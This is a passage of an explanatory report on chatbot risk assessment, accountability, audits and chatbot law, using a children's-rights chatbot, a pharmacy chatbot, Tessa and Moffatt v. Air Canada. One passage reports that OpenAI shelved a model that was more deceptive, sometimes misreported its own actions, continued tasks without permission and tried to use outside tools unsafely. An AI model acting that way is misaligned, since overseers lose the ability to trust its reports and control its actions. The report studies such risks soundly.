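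Child Rights Connect therefore wants the chatbot to distinguish reprisals from ordinary distress. If a child may be describing reprisals, the chatbot should acknowledge what the child has said, give the organisation's email address and add a reminder about digital security. It should do this even when it is unsure, because offering safety resources to a child who doesn't need them does far less harm than withholding them from one who does. This is the best reasoning in the assessment, because somebody considered how a standard remedy could hurt these users in particular and decided which error to prefer.

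The weak point is the model's ability to recognise a reprisal. For 13 of the 25 risks, Child Rights Connect says the chatbot is "trained" to behave in some way. On a bought-in platform, this training seems to consist mainly of giving the model instructions and documents, and the organisation says that retraining includes updating the documents. *SAFE-Teen* suggests that instructions are a fragile measure. Even with a prompt written to protect teenagers, chatbots failed the criterion on mental-health diagnosis in 60% of the relevant cases. That rate rose by 9.9 percentage points when a teenager pushed back against a limit. The study didn't test Advisy, whose instructions may work better, but Child Rights Connect gives no results showing that they do.

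Risk 22 is that a child writes "I am in immediate danger right now" and no member of staff knows. Advisy does not alert staff in real time. It should give a short, practical reply with the email address and tell the child that it can't call for help. Staff read conversations every three weeks and start the organisation's safeguarding procedure if they find a message like this.

If such messages arrive evenly over the three weeks, the average wait before anyone reads one is about ten days. By then the procedure can do little for that child. Advisy has no accounts, Child Rights Connect can't see users' IP addresses, and reviewers must not try to work out who wrote a conversation.

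A live alert would only partly solve the problem, because staff would know that a child was in danger but might have no way to reach them. Collecting contact details would make rescue easier, but it would also create a list of child activists that a government could demand or steal, so Child Rights Connect has good reason to choose anonymity. Its email address is the only link between staff and the child, and it works only if the child writes and somebody answers quickly. A fixed emergency reply triggered by keywords or a safe word, as in UNICEF's guides, would at least make the first response less dependent on the model.

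### How good is the assessment?

Child Rights Connect acknowledges that no chatbot design can fully protect a child whose device has spyware on it, that some countries have no safe local service to refer a child to, and that hostile governments can use the chatbot too. It also says that Advisy may help children who are already fairly safe more than those in the greatest danger, and that no single measure will solve this. These admissions suggest that the team was doing more than completing a form.

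The assessment is much weaker as a basis for deciding whether to release. It doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of the risks, except to call risk 10 one of the most severe. The hospital teams showed that such ratings are unreliable, but without any priorities, a child's anxiety about a shared tablet gets the same kind of entry as imminent arrest. The assessment calls for red-teaming and for native speakers to review answers before launch, but reports no results from either. Some measures are plainly in place, while others are listed as steps the organisation "must" take or should "consider", so a reader can't tell how much protection children have today.

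A few details conflict. Advisy's language count is "60+" in one place and "80+" in others. Staff delete conversations after 30 days according to one entry and after three weeks according to another. The deletion period matters to a child deciding whether it is safe to write.

Child Rights Connect also overstates how independent some of its safeguards are. It lists "multiple independent safeguards" against the seizure or monitoring of a child's device: no stored conversation, a session that times out, a quick-close button and advice on clearing the browser's history. These should help if a relative opens the laptop an hour later. Spyware that records the screen would defeat all four at once, as the organisation effectively admits in the same entry.

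The assessment also doesn't compare Advisy with a simpler tool. The original problem was that children couldn't find things on a website. A better search page that only showed passages from the existing resources could not invent an organisation. It would be less helpful to a child who reads poorly or writes in a language the resources don't cover, so a chatbot might still be the right choice. The comparison would have shown which benefits to children should be weighed against the chatbot's extra risk.

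### Watching for changes

A separate annex, Child Rights Connect's *Monitoring and Review Framework of the Advisy Chatbot*, covers what happens after launch:

| When | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Every three weeks | Read conversations against a checklist, then delete them all |
| Every six months | Check the documents, safety messages, answers in less common languages and unfinished actions |
| Every year | Review the platform's capacity, the data agreement and the safeguarding policy |
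| Immediately | Respond to a supplier's update, an imminent threat, an email from a child, a data breach, dangerous advice, disinformation or new supplier terms |

The rule on updates covers a risk the pharmacy chain overlooked. When staff learn that Chatbase has changed its platform or model, they must test Advisy rather than assume it still works. They check its replies to crises, its safety messages, its use of the documents and its answers in the main languages. If they have any reason to think the update has made Advisy less safe, they suspend it during the tests.

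This rule is strong but has two gaps. Child Rights Connect has asked Chatbase for advance notice but can't count on getting it, and otherwise staff look for updates during the three-weekly review. An unannounced change could therefore affect children for weeks. The organisation could narrow this gap by having software ask Advisy the same twenty crisis questions every day and alert staff when the answers change. The annex also sets no pass mark, so staff would have to decide under pressure how many bad answers are too many.

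Deleting conversations protects children if someone breaks into the account, but if staff later discover that a referral was dangerous, they can't check how often Advisy gave it. GOV.UK Chat keeps its records for a year, so its staff could check. Deletion still seems the better choice for children who may face arrest.

### Accepting the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures are in place. It is never zero for a chatbot that people use, so releasing one means accepting some risk of harm on other people's behalf. Whoever accepts that risk should know it in more specific terms than "low". For example, the person who approves the pharmacy's launch should know that the chatbot could still give two dangerous answers a month, even after 300 tests with no failures.

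That person also needs the power to refuse release. The contractor should not decide, because it gets paid for finishing, and neither should the online manager, who may have promised a launch date. The chain's chief pharmacist could judge the danger, and a director could make the decision and answer for it. Amer and colleagues call for people with enough information, time and authority to challenge a system's results or suspend it. They do not consider merely approving outputs to be responsible oversight.

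Child Rights Connect names a responsible officer for Advisy, but the same officer supervised its development and leads its reviews. Neither document records that anyone weighed the remaining risks, such as an emergency message going unread, and decided to go ahead.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks of its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address new legal requirements, is still based on the *Preparedness Framework*. All three bodies belong to a company that earns money from releases, so the arrangement depends on someone inside being willing to oppose a release.

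In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model the following month, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story, gives two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

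The decision contrasts with the one in 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update although some testers felt uneasy. This time the company had tests for the behaviour that worried its staff. Outsiders still can't tell what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell.

Shelving a model also protects only the people who would have used it after release. Staff may keep using it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that development should be safe inside the company too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection for research and internal use as well as public release.

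A decision to accept a risk covers one version of a chatbot in one use. Tessa, the chatbot that Reddy and Reddy studied, changed in both version and use. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) launched it in February 2022 as a scripted tool for preventing eating disorders, alongside a helpline staffed by people. Its early use caused no public controversy. In March 2023, shortly after the helpline's staff formed a union, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and move its services to Tessa around 1 June. NEDA denied that the union was the reason.

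Moving people from the helpline to Tessa would have increased the risk even if the chatbot had stayed the same. A clumsy answer matters less when a trained person is also available, and people who contact a helpline are likely to be more unwell than people browsing a prevention programme.

Tessa's answers had also changed, so evidence about the earlier version no longer applied. On 29 May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted evidence that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and weekly weigh-ins, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Reddy and Reddy infer that changes to its content and updates from the supplier had gone live without proper review. They describe Tessa as scripted throughout, but NEDA said it had not programmed the harmful replies, which suggests that the supplier had altered more than a few lines of script.

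Tests after every change, like those in the Advisy annex, might have caught the problem. An output filter under NEDA's control might also have caught it, since a supplier's update would not have removed the filter. Tessa also had no way to pass a worrying conversation to a person and no automatic safe mode.

NEDA suspended Tessa on 30 May, the day after Maxwell's post. The helpline was closing at the same time, so people who wanted help had to turn to outside crisis services. If NEDA had kept the helpline open until it had shown that Tessa worked in the new role, people could still have used the helpline after the chatbot was suspended.

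## When a failure map makes someone accountable

Suppose the customer who asked about benazepril kept taking it, and the medicine injured her baby. She writes to the pharmacy chain to ask how this could happen. The chain has a folder containing an FMEA worksheet, a hazard log with an owner for each risk, test results and a director's signature approving the launch. These documents are a map of the chatbot's failures, but having them doesn't mean anyone has to answer her.

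### A duty to explain

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body that can call the actor to account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition works equally well for a company.

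The chain is accountable to a pharmacy regulator if the regulator demands to know why the chatbot cleared a dangerous medicine and can fine the chain for a bad answer. Publishing the hazard log on its website only makes the chain transparent. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability but not as a form of it, because nobody in particular has to read the log and nobody can insist on a reply.

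The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts bad publicity as one, and he includes ombudsmen as forums although many of them cannot punish anyone. Consequences only have to be possible, since an actor who expects to have to explain a decision may make a better one.

People often use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" as if they meant the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that an exclusive focus on liability leaves out much of what is useful about responsibility. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, separate four kinds of responsibility:

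| Kind | What it means | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A duty to make sure something happens | The contractor has to load the pages so that the search can tell medicines apart |
| Accountability | A duty to explain what happened | The director who approved the launch has to tell the regulator how the error got through |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving moral criticism | Somebody could easily have checked the stored passages and did not |
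| Liability | A duty to compensate | The chain pays the family |

These do not always go together. If the chain pays the family on condition that they never discuss the case, it has met its liability without explaining anything. The director may also be accountable without deserving blame. Douglas and colleagues do not blame people who could not reasonably have known what would happen or who had no free choice, but neither excuse would cover the missing headings.

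Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail to meet a responsibility to someone else. To find such risks, they ask who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed to the danger. The chain decides how the chatbot works and saves staff time by using it, while customers and their families bear most of the danger. A decision-maker in this position has a reason to take too many risks.

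They compare this with robotaxis. A passenger chooses to get in, but a pedestrian has no say in whether the car is on the road. The pharmacy's customer is a little like the passenger because she chose to ask the chatbot, but her baby, like the pedestrian, had no choice. For people who can't refuse a risk, rules and a duty to explain partly substitute for having a say.

### Four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers: many hands, "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25* applies them to a radiotherapy machine that injured patients in the 1980s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates them for machine learning.

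Suppose the pharmacy chain had rented a ready-made chatbot platform instead of hiring a contractor. Three companies would then share one product, and after the benazepril case they might say the following:

| Barrier | AI company | Platform company | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | "The model answered from the passage it received." | "We loaded the pages the chain gave us." | "Our pages were correct." |
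| "Bugs" | "All language models make some mistakes." | "No search is perfect." | "It passed 300 tests." |
| Blaming the computer | "The model was overconfident." | "The algorithm picked the wrong page." | "The chatbot got it wrong, and customers should double-check." |
| Ownership without liability | Keeps its training data secret and excludes medical advice in its terms | Keeps its loading script secret and supplies the software "as is" | Tells users that they rely on answers at their own risk |

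All three statements in the first row are true, which is why the problem of many hands is so difficult. Machine learning involves even more people, because different people choose the data, train the model, select the best version and monitor it. A company that makes a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, but Cooper and colleagues think it may share the blame for a bad one if it hasn't said clearly what the model is unsuitable for. They think it is difficult but possible to trace a harm back through all these people.

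In 1996, calling an error a bug implied that it was inevitable and nobody's fault. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some errors really are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers could dismiss every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But somebody decided that 94% was good enough, and that person can explain the decision. The pharmacy's missing headings were an ordinary programming mistake, but the chain could easily pass it off as one of the errors language models are known for.

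Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can blame the user. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, which led to claims that drivers had misused it. A chatbot's warning that answers may be wrong can also shift blame to the user, even if the chain added it with good intentions.

Ownership without liability means that companies assert strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Some also refuse independent audits on the grounds that the software is a trade secret. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some harms, which would make the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it even if nobody can prove fault. The family would get compensation, but the company could pay without explaining how the error happened.

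The barriers can change. Many computer scientists came to expect developers to find and correct discrimination by algorithms, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an unavoidable feature of the data. Cooper and colleagues hope the same will happen with other harms.

### What each company can see

None of the three companies could explain the benazepril answer alone, even if they all wanted to. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues. A company can usually see its direct contractual partners but little beyond them. The chain knows the platform company but may not know which model the platform uses this month.

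*Position is Power* (2025) points out, for example, that each organisation in the supply chain can add standing instructions to the model but see only its own. The pharmacy might write "be brief" without knowing that the platform has added "reassure the customer". Either instruction could be harmless by itself.

Knowledge of the risks is split too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users best understand what they will use a system for, but may be unaware of limitations that people further up the chain have already found. The AI company might know that its model confuses similar drug names, while only the pharmacy knows that pregnant customers will ask about them.

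Even identifying the deployer can be hard. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, needed written rules to do it. It treats a supplier as the deployer if the harm came from the supplier's own handling of users' data, such as a leak. So the pharmacy would be the deployer if the chatbot gave a wrong answer about benazepril, but the platform company would be if it leaked the conversation.

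One remedy is a table of duties. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends recording who is responsible for model design, data, validation, approval to deploy, daily operation, independent audit, incident response, helping affected users and notifying regulators. The pharmacy chain could probably fill in the first few entries from its contracts. It would most likely leave independent audit and helping affected users blank, because no supplier sells it either service as part of a chatbot.

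Naming someone in the table does not give them any control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This is fair to the deployer, but a customer can't be expected to find out which layer failed. One solution, which Bovens describes, is to hold the organisation as a whole to account and leave it to sort out the individual contributions. The pharmacy chain would have to explain the whole answer to the customer and the regulator, and then demand explanations from its suppliers. It would need a contractual right to those explanations, which a small client may struggle to get.

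### Does writing failures down create accountability?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The team writes down which failures it knew about and what it did about them.
2. It names an owner for each risk.
3. Someone outside the team can read the record.
4. That person can demand answers and act on them.

If all four premises are true, an identifiable person has to explain any harm that occurs to someone who can impose consequences. That meets Bovens's definition of accountability, so the argument is valid, but any of the premises can be false.

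A written record is most useful against the excuse that nobody could have known. If the chain scored "search returns a passage about another medicine" at 405 on its worksheet, it can't later call the failure unforeseeable. But people don't write down everything they know. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the 2025 update, yet nobody had written a test for it.

A record can also put careful teams at a disadvantage. If a team lists a failure and doesn't fix it, the list is evidence against the team, and a team that never looked for failures has no such list. Lawyers may therefore advise teams to write less down. The best answer is to judge both teams by which failures were foreseeable, so that neither can use the lack of a record as a defence.

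If somebody lowered the likelihood of the wrong-medicine failure from 5 to 2 a week before launch, an investigator would want to know who did it and why, but the final version of the worksheet may not show this. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes "reviewability", another proposal by Cobbe and colleagues, under which an organisation records relevant information throughout the process, starting with the problem it wanted to solve. For the pharmacy, that would mean keeping old versions of the worksheet with dates and names.

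In June 2026 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots in their work. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, require one named owner for each use and a different person to check it. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which alternatives they considered. If the checker isn't satisfied, the owner has to do more work. In their example, Alex, an official, uses a chatbot to draft a ministerial brief on traffic congestion, and Morgan, a manager, checks how much the chatbot influenced the argument.

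These rules concern people who use a chatbot's answers, but a team releasing a chatbot could easily adopt them. Helming and Marsh warn that without a clear owner, each reviewer may assume someone else will catch a problem. The experts who analysed the radiotherapy system had the same worry.

An owner also needs enough power to do the job. If the chain makes its online manager the owner of the wrong-medicine risk, but only the platform company can see the loading script, the manager can do little except ask the company to fix problems. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) looked for named owners at the companies that develop the models. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none identified who among the staff, management or board was accountable for responsible AI. Someone may still have been accountable. Google's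 technical report, for instance, mentions a council that reviews safety assessments. But a pharmacy would not have learned from these websites who should receive a complaint about a model.

Most of the frameworks described earlier let an organisation keep its assessment private. This is sometimes justified, because a full list of weaknesses could help an attacker. The chain could publish a summary and give the complete log to a regulator or auditor.

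**Who can act on it.** This premise is the most likely to be false. Anyone can read the Advisy assessment and notice its conflicting details, but reading it doesn't give them the power to demand a correction. The pharmacy's customer would be in much the same position if she found the hazard log online. A journalist could embarrass the chain, and a regulator could do more.

So a map of failures makes an existing forum much more effective, because investigators know what to ask and whom, but it cannot create a forum. The chain could complete every form described so far and still not be accountable to anyone outside its own offices.

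### Auditors inside the company

A company can create a forum of its own. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, all but one of whom worked at Google, designed an audit that a separate team of employees carries out before launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it may affect and which principles the company has promised to follow.
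2. **Mapping.** They record who worked on the system and how its parts fit together, interview the people involved and begin an FMEA.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the data, the model and the design decisions, and have missing ones written.
4. **Testing.** They test for the risks they ranked highest.
5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results and report on what the company should change.

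Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented projects. One is software that helps officials screen reports of child abuse. The early failure analysis shows that a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The other is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. It could exclude autistic people or people from cultures where smiling in a formal photograph is unusual.

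An internal audit would address two of the barriers. The list of who did what makes the problem of many hands easier to deal with, and employees can see data and unfinished models that companies often hide from outsiders as trade secrets. At the pharmacy, an auditor would have asked the contractor to describe in writing how the pages got into the document store. Writing that description might have been enough to reveal the missing headings.

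There is no evidence yet of how often this happens, because both projects are hypothetical. The auditors also work for the company whose product they examine, and they report mainly to its managers. They can recommend abandoning a product, but the managers decide. Raji and colleagues recognise this limit and present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny, partly because the audits produce documents that outsiders can use later.

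### Objections

#### The developer marks its own work

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that AI developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds, and then judge their own safeguards sufficient. International safety standards define safety as freedom from intolerable risk and treat what is tolerable as a matter of society's values. Singhal argues that in practice the developers, whose conduct is in question, decide what is tolerable.

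Singhal is writing about the most powerful models, but the pharmacy chain did the same thing. It chose three losses, scored its own failures and decided how many dangerous answers a month it could accept. If it had left out customers who grow attached to the chatbot, nobody would have made it add them.

Defenders of developers' frameworks can reply that the frameworks already cover risks after release and give people in the company specific duties. Independent experts also drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Singhal accepts that it is reasonable to start with the developer's analysis but objects to ending there. This seems right. The people who built a system know most about how it can fail, and an outsider was unlikely to guess that a script had dropped the headings. But outsiders can add risks to the list and set the pass mark before the tests. Singhal leaves open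 whether developers' safeguards work, so the argument is about who should decide, not how dangerous the products are.

#### People fill in the forms for show

One of the teams that Nahar and colleagues observed filled in its responsible-AI templates after the work was over. A failure map filled in afterward looks like any other and may be tidier than most.

Helming and Marsh call the equivalent problem among reviewers "rubber-stamping". They suggest checking whether the approver can point to any alternatives considered or suggestions rejected, and sending the work back if there is no trace of real checks. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions on checklists. "Describe how you checked that the search finds the right medicine" is harder to answer without doing the work than "Have you tested the search?"

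Someone can still answer, particularly by having a language model write the description, so a checker should compare part of the record with the system itself. At the pharmacy, the checker could open ten stored passages and see whether each one names its medicine.

#### The wrong person takes the blame

Naming an owner can also protect the people above them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the passengers. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also do much of the work that prevents failures, but the AI gets the credit.

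The pharmacy's duty pharmacist could easily end up taking the blame. Suppose the pharmacist approves 200 answers a shift, corrects six and misses one error. The chain's monthly report would make the chatbot look accurate and the pharmacist look careless. It would omit the manager's limit of 30 seconds per answer.

The owner of a risk should therefore be someone who controls the budget and staffing that affect it. The log should also record requests that managers refused. If the pharmacist asked for more time and the manager said no, the manager should have to explain that decision. Bovens thinks it is fairest to judge individuals by what they contributed, although outsiders often start with the person at the top because that is simpler.

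Singhal describes the opposite problem, in which people blame the machine. Saying that a model "went rogue" draws attention away from the people who trained it, connected it to tools or set its limits. Singhal proposes that incident reports cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

### Outsiders grade the developers

In late 2025 the non-profit SaferAI tested how much outsiders could learn from what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' documents on how they manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

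| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have written much better documents using only existing practices.

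Several of the weakest areas matter for accountability. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for risk in any detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so a reader can't show that a company has broken its commitment.

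The grades measure documents, and a company's practice could be better or worse than its document. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report its framework had promised. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding for a young industry. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another group of graders, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5%, compared with SaferAI's 21%, so the ranking depends a lot on what graders count. Some of the documents have changed since, including Anthropic's.

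The pharmacy chain can't learn from any of this whether a model gives safe advice about medicines, because the frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons. But the exercise shows that outside readers can find vague promises and compare companies without any official power. A bad grade from them could damage a company's reputation, but they could not make anyone answer a question.

### The case for external audit

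An external auditor with access to a company's records could check whether its practice matches its documents. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent auditing, outsiders can't distinguish a company with good practice and thin documents from one with poor practice and thorough documents. An external auditor also has less reason to want the launch to go ahead, and may notice risks that everyone inside the company has stopped seeing. Raji and colleagues cite an external audit of facial analysis software that found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

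Access is the biggest practical obstacle. External auditors can often only send a system questions and read its replies. At the pharmacy, an auditor limited to final answers could easily miss a fault that would soon show up in the retrieved passages. Companies have secrets to protect, and customers' conversations contain medical details, but signing a confidentiality agreement and removing names from the records would address much of this.

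Another problem is that external audits usually happen after release, when some users have already suffered the harm. An audit before release would need a fixed version of the chatbot, and its results would become less reliable with every update.

An auditor's independence is hard to guarantee if the company chooses and pays them. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could satisfy their criterion for third-party audits with an auditor who lacked expertise or independence. A regulator or an industry fund could choose the auditor instead.

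An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. If the only standard is the company's own policy, the auditor can confirm that the chain followed its rules but not that the rules were good. Raji and colleagues point to research on tax audits, where a fixed and well-tested method made companies more willing to accept the results. There is no equally settled method for auditing chatbots.

Cost matters most to small deployers. The pharmacy chain could hardly afford a full examination of the AI company's model, and it would be wasteful for every customer to commission one. One auditor could examine the model and another the platform, and both could share their results with deployers. The chain would pay only for an examination of its own pages, its instructions and the way it uses the product. It would still have to test the whole chatbot, because the benazepril failure arose from the interaction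 between parts that different companies supplied.

For a chatbot of this size, the auditor could be a pharmacist from outside the chain, working with a software specialist for a few days before launch. They would need to see the stored passages, the old versions of the hazard log and the test results. Bovens observes that public audit offices can usually expose mismanagement but not end it, and rely on parliament to put pressure on those in charge. An auditor who finds the pharmacy's missing headings would likewise need a regulator, or someone else with the power to stop the launch, to take the finding seriously if the director ignored it.

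## What the law asks for, before release and after harm

New laws about what a company must do before release give regulators the power to act on an auditor's findings. Courts can act on those findings mainly under much older rules about paying for harm. Few of the new laws would cover the pharmacy's chatbot, but the older rules very probably would.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, imposes the most detailed duties, but most of them apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. Most customer-service chatbots belong to neither group. The pharmacy's chatbot might count as a medical device if the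 chain intended it to guide decisions about treatment.

In that case the provider, probably the chain itself, would need a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Evaluate those risks, and the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
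3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data from after the release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then inform deployers. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This would stop companies from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

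Article 9 doesn't set the threshold, though. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges. The provider makes the first judgement, so Singhal's objection that developers assess their own work applies here too. The article also applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which might exclude the risk created by the manager's decision to end pharmacist cover at eight o'clock.

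Some deployers must do their own fundamental rights assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as healthcare, and certain users such as banks and insurers. They must do the assessment before first using the system and, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, keep it up to date. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, they must describe who could be harmed, which rights are at risk, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if things go wrong. They then send the results to the authority that supervises AI products.

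But the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* limits the duty to systems on the list of uses. A pharmacy chatbot that was high-risk only because it was a medical device would not need this assessment, although a pharmacy is the sort of business that *Recital 96* describes.

One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary chatbots. The European Commission explains that providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an exception for cases where this is already "obvious". AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. However, a developer can comply without looking for failures.

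### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the listed uses, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Chatbots change so often that most may not keep the exemption for long, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new version of the underlying model as a significant change.

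The amendments also deal with suppliers that know more than their customers. If a company buys a system and turns it into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider has to tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The AI company might then have to tell the pharmacy chain that its model confuses similar drug names. But the original provider has neither duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the AI company's terms could be enough to do that.

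A separate rule partly makes up for this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Under the amendments, breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now enforces the law for companies that make both the model and the chatbot. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can order a company to keep documents and to explain how its system works. A company that refuses can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers make the AI Office a forum in Bovens's full sense. National authorities would supervise the pharmacy's chatbot instead, because it runs on another company's model.

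Since 2 December 2026, a new rule in the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This includes systems with an innocent purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider of an image-generating chatbot can't escape the ban by not testing whether it produces such images. The safeguards must also "demonstrably" work, which would be hard to show without test results.

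### Utah and California

Utah rewards assessment but does not require it. Under House Bill 452, passed in 2025, the supplier of a mental-health chatbot can defend itself against some legal claims with a written policy. The policy must describe how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, identifies reasonably foreseeable harms, involves licensed therapists and responds to users in immediate danger. The supplier must also have filed the policy with the state and followed it, so a policy written after a complaint would not help.

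One of the standards is nearly impossible to test. The policy must explain how the supplier ensures that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist. To check this, the supplier would need to know how often therapists harm their clients, which few people have measured.

California's Senate Bill 243, also from 2025, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services, and the operator must publish details of it on its website. Because the law specifies this failure, operators don't have to think of it themselves, but they also don't have to look for any others. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would probably not protect the widower who chats with the pharmacy's bot every evening.

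| Law | Who does the work | Which failures | When | Who sees the result | What follows from neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights | Before release and throughout use | Authorities and, for some products, an outside assessor | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers of listed systems | Harm to fundamental rights | Before first use | Supervising authority | National penalties |
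| Utah, House Bill 452 | Supplier that wants the defence | Reasonably foreseeable harms to users | Before release and regularly afterwards | State consumer protection division | Supplier loses the defence |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Content about suicide and self-harm | While the chatbot is in use | Public and, from July 2027, a state office | Injured users can sue |

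None of the four would clearly have made the chain check its medicine pages before launch.

### A refund from Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight. Its chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, applied for the reduced fare within a week and spent months asking for the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't pay.

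The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements, and the tribunal found all of them:

- **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- **A false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page.
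- **Negligence.** Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
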